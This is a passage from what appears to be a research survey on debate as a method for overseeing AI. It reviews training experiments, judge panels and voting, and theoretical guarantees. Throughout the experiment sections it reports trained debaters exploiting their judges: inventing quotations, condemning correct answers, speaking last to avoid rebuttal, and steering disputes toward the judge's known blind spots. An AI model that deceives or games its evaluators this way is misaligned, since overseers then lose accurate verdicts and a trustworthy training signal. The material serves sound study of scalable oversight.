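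The cooperative debates that worked well for Chen and colleagues relied on prompts asking debaters to concede good points. Debaters may stop following such prompts if training rewards them for refusing to concede.

In a more welcome case, training also overrode a prompt to give wrong answers. The proposer followed the prompt at first but eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as before, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. The researchers describe this as a mild test, and it leaves open whether debate would correct a model that had learned dishonesty in earlier training.

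### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it could probably no longer solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped more. With both changes, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and a critic.

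The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky's team had found the same with untrained debaters in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), but warned that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

With the weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations and accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Rebuttals might help because they let the proposer say that a quotation is false. In the runs with rebuttals, the judge focused more on the mathematics, although the proposer also used its rebuttals for emphatic formatting and accusations.

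With a rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for final accuracy than the starting level. If so, a developer would need to keep testing the judge on problems with known answers as training proceeds, not only once beforehand.

### Critics rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth

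An obvious remedy is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict, instead of whenever it rejects the answer. This requires official answers, so it cannot be used where debate is most needed, but it can show what the critic can do. Kenton and colleagues tried it with a fixed proposer, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers first rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They then rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and progress was slow. The critic could learn to recognise many errors but had trouble learning how to convince the judge of them. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its initial assessment too rarely.

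The result is consistent with the logic debates in Kenton's 2024 study, where the judge often failed to recognise a correct refutation. It also helps explain why critics turned to bluster. If a true objection and a false one are about equally likely to succeed, training does little to favour looking for true ones.

### An experiment in which the judge got worse

Another team trained debaters on mathematics in 2026 and saw a different pattern. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and their main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. The proposer ended up more accurate than one trained without a critic and less accurate than one trained on official answers.

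The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer debate, where each side spoke twice, the critic often agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps. The same thing happened more slowly when a copy of Qwen was the judge.

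| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems | Hard competition problems | Harder part of MATH, an older collection |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
| Debate runs | Four in the main comparison | One for each set-up |
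| Proposer's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |
| Judge | MCC held for much longer than in the baseline | Rejected more and more right answers |

The Qwen team blamed the rules of the debate, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, had no incentive to be honest, and spoke last. These are real weaknesses, but the critic in the main Gemini experiment had the same incentive and also spoke last, so the rules alone cannot explain why the results differ.

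Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them before training and was good at judging solutions to them, so it had little left to learn about mathematics. This explanation also makes sense for the critic. When nearly every solution is correct, a critic can seldom win with a true objection, so training mostly rewards false ones.

The length of the critiques may matter at least as much. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, far more than the Gemini critic's word limit did. Without that limit, the Gemini critic also came to dominate the debate. The two experiments therefore agree more than their main results suggest, since in both, a critic allowed to write at length learned to exploit the judge. But the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive.

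The Qwen team proposed penalising critics for objections that the proposer can show are baseless, and having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They were unsure whether such fixes would make the procedure reliable or whether each would expose another weakness. Carro and colleagues reviewed both experiments in October 2026 and still described the exploitation of judges as an open problem.

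### How a model can improve while its judge gets worse

The Qwen proposer kept improving while the judge rejected more and more of its correct answers. This was possible because training depends on the difference between how the judge treats right and wrong answers, and a judge can become much less accurate while keeping most of that difference.

Let $a$ be the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, $b$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and $q$ the chance that the proposer is right. The proposer's average reward is then

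$$R = qa + (1-q)b = b + q(a-b)$$

If the proposer becomes ten percentage points more accurate, its reward rises by a tenth of $a - b$, so $a - b$ measures its incentive to be right. The table shows three invented judges, each ruling on 1,000 answers, 700 of which are right.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Gap | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 84% | 0.61 |
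| Exploited by the critic | 50% | 5% | 45 points | 64% | 0.43 |
| Exploited by the proposer | 99% | 95% | 4 points | 71% | 0.12 |

The judge in the second row rejects half of all right answers and has the lowest accuracy, yet it gives the proposer three quarters of the original incentive. The judge in the third row is more accurate but almost useless for training. If the proposer improved from 70% to 80% accuracy, its reward would rise by only 0.4 points, so it would gain more reward from a trick that made any answer one point more likely to be accepted. MCC, unlike accuracy, ranks the three judges correctly by how useful they are for training, which is a good reason to report it in training studies.

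The second row resembles the Qwen experiment, and the third resembles the Gemini baseline. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studied debate training in July 2026, also says that the proposer can improve even if the judge's accuracy doesn't rise, as long as the judge's verdicts are informative on average.

In this simple model, accepting ten more of every hundred wrong answers shrinks the gap exactly as much as rejecting ten more of every hundred right ones. False positives therefore aren't always more harmful than false negatives, but they are when the proposer can cause them at will, because it can then raise its reward without solving anything.

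A critic can exploit the judge only up to a point without harming the proposer. If the judge rejects everything, $a$ and $b$ are both zero and the reward no longer depends on being right. The Gemini critic without a word limit came close to winning every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The Qwen run may have stopped before reaching that point, or the weak judge may have kept a large enough gap between $a$ and $b$ to be useful. The published results do not show which happened.

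A judge's errors also don't always average out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the debaters see only the verdicts, not the true answers. It constructs cases in which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if every verdict is sound, but $k$ corrupted verdicts force every learner to make at least a constant multiple of $dk$ mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, $k$ wrong labels add about $k$ mistakes plus smaller terms. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less harm in typical training, but they show that a low rate of wrong verdicts does not guarantee a low rate of wrong answers.

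### Imitating training by selecting the best of many samples

Training runs are expensive, and their failures are hard to interpret because they may come from either the debate rules or the training settings. Arcadia Alignment used selection as a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. Weaker open models judged the results by estimating the probability that each solution was right.

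The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the best of $n$ solutions, as scored by the judge. If the $N$ solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of choosing the one with rank $r$ is

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when $n$ is 1 and about an 18% chance when $n$ is 10. The same calculation applies to the critic, which picks the critique that most lowers the judge's score. Raising $n$ for either player simulates training that player harder.

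The 28 questions were programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Without a critic, choosing more selectively made the programming answers less accurate even as the judge's approval rose, but it raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

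Optimising the critic, however, made almost no difference. A critic that submitted its first attempt helped the proposer about as much as one that submitted the best of ten. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged over them. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the judge assess each solution several times.

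This conflicts with the Gemini study, in which preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic. The most likely reason is that selection is a weaker test than training. Selection works on one question at a time, so it cannot find a trick that works on every question, and a proposer under light pressure has not yet learned to get past an ordinary critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimising the critic might help only once the proposer starts exploiting the debate. Its experiment was also too noisy to detect small gains.

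One of its examples shows that a judge can reach the right verdict through a wrong argument. A program was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, the correct answer is 5, but the program gives 6. The weaker of two critiques also calculated 6, declared that the program had passed, and left the judge giving the program a 59% chance of being right. The stronger one calculated 4, which was also wrong but differed from the program's answer, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

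A critic in training would earn full reward for that second critique, but also for an equally confident miscalculation about a correct program if the judge believed it.

### Judges that train as well

All of these judges stayed fixed while the debaters changed. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained strongly enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it. Using a critic is one way to prevent this, and updating the judge is another.

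In August 2026, researchers tested both in a new version of the 2018 pixel experiment. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four of a picture's 36 squares, which the players chose. One player claimed that the picture showed something, such as the digit 7, and tried to make the judge agree. In debates, an opponent chose two of the four squares. The players were search programs, and the researchers could weaken them by making them choose at random among their better moves.

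With a fixed judge, the consultant became less honest as it became stronger. On six sets of images, the share of pictures it named correctly fell by 3 to 23 points between the weakest consultant and the strongest. An opponent kept the first player from exploiting the judge, and the share stayed within about four points of where it began. But the first player never did much better than it would have by averaging the judge's guesses over every possible choice of squares.

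A stronger opponent generally made the first player's claims slightly more honest but made the judge less likely to name the picture correctly. Both effects also appeared in the Qwen experiment.

New judges were then trained on the choices that players made against them, using the true labels. Once the judge could also see the first player's claim, debate lost its advantage over a consultant. On handwritten digits, the consultant named 94.4% of pictures correctly. The first player in a debate named 93.4% to 94.1% correctly when each side moved once, and 88.3% to 88.9% when each moved twice. The judges had mostly learned to believe the claim, but they penalised it often enough to keep the player honest.

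There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to language models. If it did, a critic would mainly be a substitute for a better judge. But the players here could only reveal squares, so they couldn't explain anything, and random squares from a picture are far more informative than random sentences from a long document. How the judge was trained also mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained judges only to say whether the claim was right, which is the question the judges in the mathematics experiments had to answer, most of the players named about 10% of pictures correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes.

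Training the judge also requires correct answers to train on. A developer could update the judge on problems with known answers while the debaters train on harder ones, but this would fix only the judge's weaknesses that appear on both kinds of problem.

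## Is a vote or a panel more reliable than one judge?

A panel is more reliable than a single judge to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Language models often make the same ones, so enlarging a panel of models usually helps only a little. Discussion among judges has had mixed results, and in one experiment forcing the judges to agree made their verdicts worse.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

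The mathematical case for panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of judges each pick the correct side with probability $p$, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as the panel grows. If $p$ is below one half, it falls towards 0.

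If three judges are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. With seven such judges, the figure is about 87%.

Now suppose that on half the questions all seven judges share one verdict, which is right 70% of the time, and that they err independently on the rest. The panel is right on 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.874 = 79% of questions. That is about as good as three independent judges, and adding more judges could not raise the figure above 85%. A single judge that is right 80% of the time would beat this panel.

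Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, express the same limit with a formula. If $K$ judges each err with probability $\epsilon$ and any two have an error correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the share of judges who err is

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The example with half the verdicts shared has a correlation of 0.5. Seven judges with that correlation reduce the variance only as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and an unlimited number would match two. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 between different companies' models rating résumés. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would match about 1.5 independent judges.

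### Why copies of one model add little

If copies of a model always give their most likely answer, they all return the same verdict, so a vote among them changes nothing. If they sample their answers at random, a vote removes some of the random errors but not the systematic ones.

Suppose a model picks the correct side 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, which involves something it misunderstands. It is right 70% of the time overall. A vote of seven copies is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so the panel is right about 75% of the time, and adding more copies cannot raise its accuracy above 75%.

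| Judges, each right 70% of the time | Independent errors | One shared verdict on half the questions | Copies that misunderstand a quarter of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| 7 | 87% | 79% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% | 75% |

Real copies of a model give results similar to those in the last column. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model vote on six sets of questions, most of which asked which of two responses was better. Across 22 combinations of model and question set, voting beat a single verdict by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and the largest gain was 3.1.

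### People who vote after a debate

Carro and colleagues also combined human judges' verdicts on their technology debates into group decisions. A plain majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. A vote weighted by each person's stated confidence was right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% afterwards. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

Most of that improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. After a debate, individual verdicts from the same pool of people were right 61.3% of the time, so the plain vote added about one point and the weighted vote four. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 67% of the time, close to the weighted vote's result.

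Voting also lowered accuracy before the debates. Individual verdicts were right only about 47% of the time at that stage, and a majority does worse than its members when they are right less than half the time. So the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% is larger than the improvement a panel offers over a single judge who has read the same debate.

Weighting votes by confidence is sensible, because people's more confident verdicts were more often right after a debate. But the evidence that it beats plain voting is weak. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups, which would mean the two methods differed by two groups.

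Discussion did not clearly improve the accuracy of people who had already read the debate. Some participants talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator keeping the conversation going. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Other participants discussed the debate with two language models, each of which argued for one of the two claims. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

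### Model panels with assigned beliefs

The model panels had either three or seven judges, each assigned a true or false belief about the topic. The beliefs were always split two to one or four to three. The majority held the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half.

This is a poor test of whether larger panels are more accurate. If every judge followed its assigned belief, a panel of any size would be right exactly half the time. The researchers had fixed the errors in advance, so a larger panel had no independent mistakes to cancel out.

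| Panel | Final accuracy, three judges | Final accuracy, seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4, plain vote | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Copies, confidence-weighted vote | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Copies, discussion without a required consensus | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Copies, discussion with forced consensus | 44.0% | Not tested |
| Mixed models, discussion without a required consensus | 63.1% | 64.3% |

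None of the differences between three and seven judges was statistically significant. The 62.1% for seven judges with weighted votes looks promising, but those panels had scored 63.1% before they read the debate. (In the rows for discussion without a required consensus, the figures are the average accuracy of individual judges, because those panels gave no joint verdict.)

When panels were forced to reach consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = 0.022). The drop came mostly from panels that had started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

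The judges tended to conform. In panels of three copies of the same judge, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, while a judge in the majority did so 8.2% of the time. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

When the judges were copies of the same model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's side more often if they had been right than if they had been wrong, by 25.8% to 17.7% in panels of three and 16.5% to 8.6% in panels of seven. This happened even though the outnumbered judges who were right had been slightly more confident. Conformity alone would not explain the difference, because it would affect both groups equally. One possible reason is that wrong answers were easier to argue for. Another, which Carro and colleagues also raise, is that the models held the assigned false beliefs more firmly.

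The mixed panels drew on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the seven-judge version, minorities that were wrong switched sides 27.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% for minorities that were right. Discussion raised the judges' average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). With three judges, mixed panels had a smaller advantage over panels made up of copies of the same model, and that advantage could have been due to chance.

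The mixed panels' improvement could come from either the variety of models or the different personas, with their own demographic details, that the researchers gave the judges. The researchers also did not test a plain vote in these panels. Discussion can raise the average member's accuracy just by moving members towards the majority, and a vote would provide that benefit without any discussion.

### Juries of small models

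*SLMJURY* did not assign beliefs to the judges on its panels, so any errors they shared came from the models themselves. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 open models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. Each configuration produced 64,824 judgments on mathematics, science and general reasoning.

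Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was the best single judge, with an accuracy of 89.55%. The researchers then tried all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury scored 89.61%, which is 0.06 percentage points higher. The standard error of each score is about 0.12 points, and picking the best of ten juries after seeing the results inflates its score, so the jury was effectively no better than Phi-4 alone.

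That jury's majority was wrong in more than 10% of its verdicts, but would have been wrong in only about 3% if its three members had erred independently. Some of the shared errors may be faults in the answer key, although Laddha and colleagues expect that the program checking the solutions misread only a small fraction of them.

They also had judges debate one another. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they never agreed. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. The best group of different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. The researchers suggest that a bare verdict of correct or incorrect gives judges little to discuss, so judges can adopt a confident mistake without examining the reasons for it.

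### Judges that gained from discussion

Hu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. In their experiments, seven copies of a model gave verdicts, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers for up to ten rounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with discussion than with a vote on all six question sets. Its largest gain, from 77.8% to 81.8%, was on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which of two responses follows an instruction better.

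The other models had less consistent results. Over all 22 combinations, discussion beat the vote in 15, lost in six and tied in one, and the average gain was only 0.3 points. On questions about whether statements about sport were plausible, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% with a vote and 74.0% with discussion. Most of the differences are within the margin of error.

On JudgeBench, a collection of difficult pairs of responses, the seven copies were unanimous in most cases by the second round, whether they were right or wrong. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among judges who have not read one another's views.

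The paper also offers a proof that discussion beats an initial majority vote. It uses Estornell and Liu's framework of inferred concepts. The main assumptions are:

- The true concept makes a correct answer more likely than any false concept does.
- Every judge finds the question more probable under the true concept than under any false one.
- No judge rules out any concept in advance.
- Once the concept is fixed, the judges' responses are independent, and each depends only on the concept and the model.
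- At least one first-round response fits the true concept better than it fits any false one.

The second assumption almost rules out shared misconceptions, as Estornell and Liu define them, so the theorem does not cover the cases where a panel most needs help.

Another problem is that the proof treats the first vote as at most slightly more accurate than the average judge, and the difference as negligible when there are many judges. For independent judges, Condorcet's theorem implies the opposite. If each judge is 70% accurate, a majority vote of seven is 17 points more accurate than the average judge, and the gap approaches 30 points as the panel grows. At best, the proof shows that discussion improves the average judge, not that it beats a vote.

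The proof does not fully support even the weaker claim, because it assumes that one good response is enough to raise accuracy in every round. Several responses that fit the same false concept can outweigh the good one. The case for discussion therefore depends on the experiments, which support it mainly for Gemini.

### Biases that spread between judges

A second opinion might remove a judge's bias. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested this by having a judge compare two responses and then debate its verdict with a critic. They checked whether the final verdict stayed the same after changes that should not matter, such as swapping the order of the responses or adding a statement that most people preferred one of them.

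Consistency fell after the first exchange for every pairing of judge and critic. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap in order fell from 82% to 72%. Consistency neither recovered nor fell much further in later rounds.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying bias, but they measured consistency, not accuracy. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree with the judge. If that made verdicts more random, consistency would fall even without an increase in the judge's preference for a position or length.

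A second judge seems to help with a bias when it doesn't share that bias. When GPT-4o-mini judged alone, it kept 79% of its verdicts after the responses switched order. It kept 65% after three rounds with a copy of itself as the critic, and 83% when the critic was a model that the researchers had modified to ignore the order of the responses.

In another arrangement, several models judged separately, and a final judge read their verdicts before giving its own or choosing one of theirs. This was about as consistent as a single judge, and sometimes more consistent when the order changed. With GPT-4o-mini as the final judge reading four models' verdicts, consistency when the order was swapped rose from 79% to 85% on one of the two datasets.

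Discussion can also make a panel too harsh. *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry in Multi-Agent LLM Judges* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired a strict judge with a lenient one, let them revise their scores over four rounds and averaged the results. Human graders gave a set of Korean student essays an average of 3.49 out of 5, while a single neutral judge gave 3.35 and the pair gave 2.90. The pair's ranking of the essays was also further from the human graders' ranking than the single judge's was.

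The cause was mainly the strict role, not the discussion. When both judges had the same neutral instructions, their scores averaged 3.25 and stayed much closer to the human scores. The strict and lenient pair did worse when the judges shared only their reasons and not their scores. The study shows that opposite biases need not cancel out, but because it used quality scores, it does not show how often a panel would pick the wrong side of a factual debate.

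### A vote among the debaters

A developer could also drop the judge and let the debating models vote. Two debaters on opposite sides would always tie, so voting is an option only when several models answer freely. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the earliest designs in which a judge decides the final answer. Designs that follow Du and colleagues usually take a majority vote instead.

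Models that are going to vote may not need to debate first, because the gains credited to debate may come from pooling several answers rather than from the arguments. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, describe this as a central concern in the work that doubts the value of debate, and they cite *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) as part of that work.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared votes taken before and after two rounds of discussion. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested each team on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics.

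| Questions | Teams that improved after discussion | Teams that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0 | 10 |
| General knowledge | 3 | 7 |
| School mathematics | 6 | 4 |

The worst result came from a team of one Llama and two Mistral models, whose accuracy on general knowledge fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Models often dropped correct answers after reading another model's faulty reasoning. Many of the other changes were only one or two percentage points, and all three models are old and weak by current standards.

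Wu and colleagues found large gains from discussion on a different kind of task, logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. A team of models discussed one character at a time, revised their answers and then voted. On puzzles with four characters, the team completely solved 17.3% before discussion and 69.3% after. With eight characters, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

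The models still conformed to the majority. A model that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the rate at which a model in it corrected itself ranged from 3.6% for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to the final accuracy than any other kind of change.

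The two studies are consistent if discussion helps when the models can check each other's answers. Models can check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle against the characters' statements, but they have no test that firm for an answer to a common-sense question. However, part of the gain could also have come from two other features of Wu and colleagues' procedure: it gave each model more chances to reason about every character, and it allowed a stronger model, such as GPT-5, to break ties.

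### When an adjudicator can recover a correct minority

Suppose the tenant asks three models whether she can sublet. Two quote clause 14 and answer yes, and the third quotes the schedule that suspends the clause and answers no. A majority vote gives the wrong answer because it ignores the reasons behind each answer. An adjudicator that reads the schedule's heading can side with the third model. If no model had quoted the schedule, an adjudicator limited to the transcript could not have corrected the error either.

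In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a majority vote misses a right answer that at least one model found. They collected about nine solutions to each of 220 competition mathematics problems, three from each of three models. At least one solution had the right answer on 83.6% of the problems, but a majority vote chose it on only 72.2%. A judge that always picked the right answer when it was available would therefore have scored 11.4 percentage points higher than the vote.

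An imperfect adjudicator can also overrule a majority that was right. Let $a$ be the share of problems on which some model has the right answer and $v$ the share on which the vote chooses it. If the adjudicator recovers a fraction $r$ of the right answers that the vote misses and keeps a fraction $t$ of those it finds, its accuracy is

$$tv + r(a-v)$$

Because the majority is usually right, keeping its correct answers matters more than recovering the minority's. With these figures, an adjudicator that recovered half of the answers the vote missed would still do worse than the vote if it lost more than 8% of the answers the vote got right.

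Lee and colleagues tested a method in which three models approved or rejected each candidate answer on several criteria, and the answer with the most approvals won. The published rates imply that, out of 1,000 problems, this method would recover 46 of the 114 answers that a plain vote missed but lose 79 of the 722 that the vote got right. It scored below the plain vote for all four combinations of models.

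Their own method would recover 61 and lose about 12. It keeps one solution for each distinct answer and rewrites them all in the same plain style, so that the adjudicators can't tell how many models gave each answer and have fewer clues about which model wrote each solution. Three models then choose, and if they disagree, each chooses again after seeing a second solution for the strongest rival to its first choice. Seeing the second solution changed 59.8% of wrong choices but only 19.1% of right ones, so the final decision favours choices that the models don't change.

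The method uses the models' conformity as a test. If a model switches its choice when the rival answer appears twice, its reasons for the first choice were probably weak. Part of the effect may come from new reasoning in the second solution, but an exact copy of the rival's first solution worked nearly as well, changing 56.2% of wrong choices and 18.9% of right ones.

The gain depends on the adjudicators being able to check the solutions. Lee and colleagues tested only mathematics, with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the solutions were honest attempts to find the answer. A debater trained to win would try to make a wrong minority answer look like a right one that the majority had missed, and it would have more chances to succeed with an adjudicator willing to overrule majorities.

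## Do the theoretical guarantees hold when the judge makes mistakes?

The guarantees can hold if the judge's mistakes are random, but not if they are systematic. In theory, ideal debaters lead the judge to the answer it would reach by examining every possible argument. If the judge always gets certain claims wrong, that answer may be wrong too, and a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards those claims.

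### From checking one proof to judging a debate

The best-known guarantee comes from *AI safety via debate*. The proof uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. It replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, and assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

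If a single advocate gives this judge a proof to check, the judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if hard to find. A very large sudoku is an example.

Some claims have no short proof of this kind. To prove that White can force a win in a board game, an advocate would have to list a winning answer to every possible reply by Black, and the list multiplies with each move. In a debate, an opponent plays Black's best replies, so the judge has to follow only one game. White's claim is true if

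$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1$$

White has a first move $x_1$ such that, for any reply $x_2$ by Black, White has a further move $x_3$, and so on, until the judge $H$ looks at the finished game and sees that White has won.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates of this form can settle every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

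### How a dispute narrows to one claim

*AI safety via debate* illustrates this with the question of how many primes there are between 2 and one million. The true number is 78,498, but suppose the proposer says 78,499. The proposer must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong, and the critic points to it. The proposer then splits that half in the same way.

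After about 20 splits, a single number is left, say 341, and the proposer has to claim that it is prime. The judge finds that it is 11 × 31, and the proposer loses. If the proposer had given the true total and split it correctly each time, the critic would have had no false count to point to.

The judge has only added some numbers and tested one number for primality. Counting the primes among numbers of up to 100 digits would take about 330 splits, although no computer could test every number in that range.

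Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, the proposer writes down the result of every step in a computation, where each step combines two bits into one. The critic then points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the critic's pointer, the two bits that went into that step and the bit that came out. For a computation of $s$ steps, this takes

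$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. Doubling the length of the computation adds just one bit.

The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. The proposer writes out every step the judge would take in assessing a long debate, and the critic points to one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For a million-bit input, the judge must read at least roughly 20 bits if the answer depends on the whole input. If assessing the original debate took $n^2$ steps for an input of $n$ bits, the proof would guarantee only that about 43 bits are enough. Their illustration that around 20 bits are enough however complex the problem is therefore too optimistic.

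The judge still reads very little, so its whole verdict depends on one small check. If it gets that check wrong, it gets the answer wrong, even if the rest of the transcript is sound.

### What the 2018 result assumes

The 2018 proposal calls its complexity results analogies. They depend on several conditions that real debates may not meet:

- The judge always rules correctly on the final claim.
- The designer can choose the judge. The theorem says that a suitable judging algorithm exists for each problem in PSPACE, which is no guarantee that a given person or language model will do.
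- Each debater always finds its best statement, however much computing that takes.
- One debater's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to collude.
- A false answer always has a smaller false part that the critic can point to.

The last condition fails for some questions even with a perfect judge. If the debate is about a simulation with random noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible and none is wrong, but the outcome is extremely unlikely.

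Irving and colleagues thought that once judges were good enough, debate would probably be limited only by the debaters' ability, but they did not know whether people were good enough. One worry was that the final claim might be simple in form but use many concepts the judge doesn't know, as when debaters dispute one line of a proof thousands of pages long.

### Random and systematic mistakes

If a judge rules wrongly at random 10% of the time, asking it three times and taking the majority verdict cuts the error rate to 2.8%, and asking nine times cuts it to about 0.09%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this kind of vote in a proof to turn a judge that errs at random up to a third of the time into one that doesn't err. The judge needs to read only a modest number of extra bits.

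Running the judge repeatedly does not correct a systematic mistake. Suppose the judge of the prime debate tests a number $p$ by checking whether $2^p - 2$ is divisible by $p$. Every prime passes this test, but some composite numbers also pass. There are fewer than 250 of these up to one million, and the smallest is 341. The judge is right about 99.98% of the numbers in that range, but it will call 341 prime every time it is run.

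The proposer can now win with its false total of 78,499 by counting 341 as a prime and getting everything else right. An honest critic looking for the error repeatedly picks the half whose count is wrong until it reaches 341, where the judge rules for the proposer.

A critic willing to exploit the judge could respond by leading the dispute to 561, another composite that passes the test. The proposer would then lose for having correctly left it out. The only total that survives every such challenge is the count of all numbers that pass the judge's test, so a debate between ideal debaters settles on the judge's own wrong answer.

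Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the 2018 proposal, has described the problem similarly. He sees debate as a fast way to evaluate a huge computation without following every branch. Debate is safe only if the full computation would be safe, even if it were changed slightly, and if training leads to something close to it. Systematic human bias can spoil the full computation, whatever the rules of the debate.

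### How easily a debater can find a mistake

Few questions offer a million possible final claims, and the judge may have no mistakes among those that a particular question does offer. If the judge errs on a share $e$ of final claims and the debater can choose among $m$ independent ones, the chance that at least one of them is a mistake is

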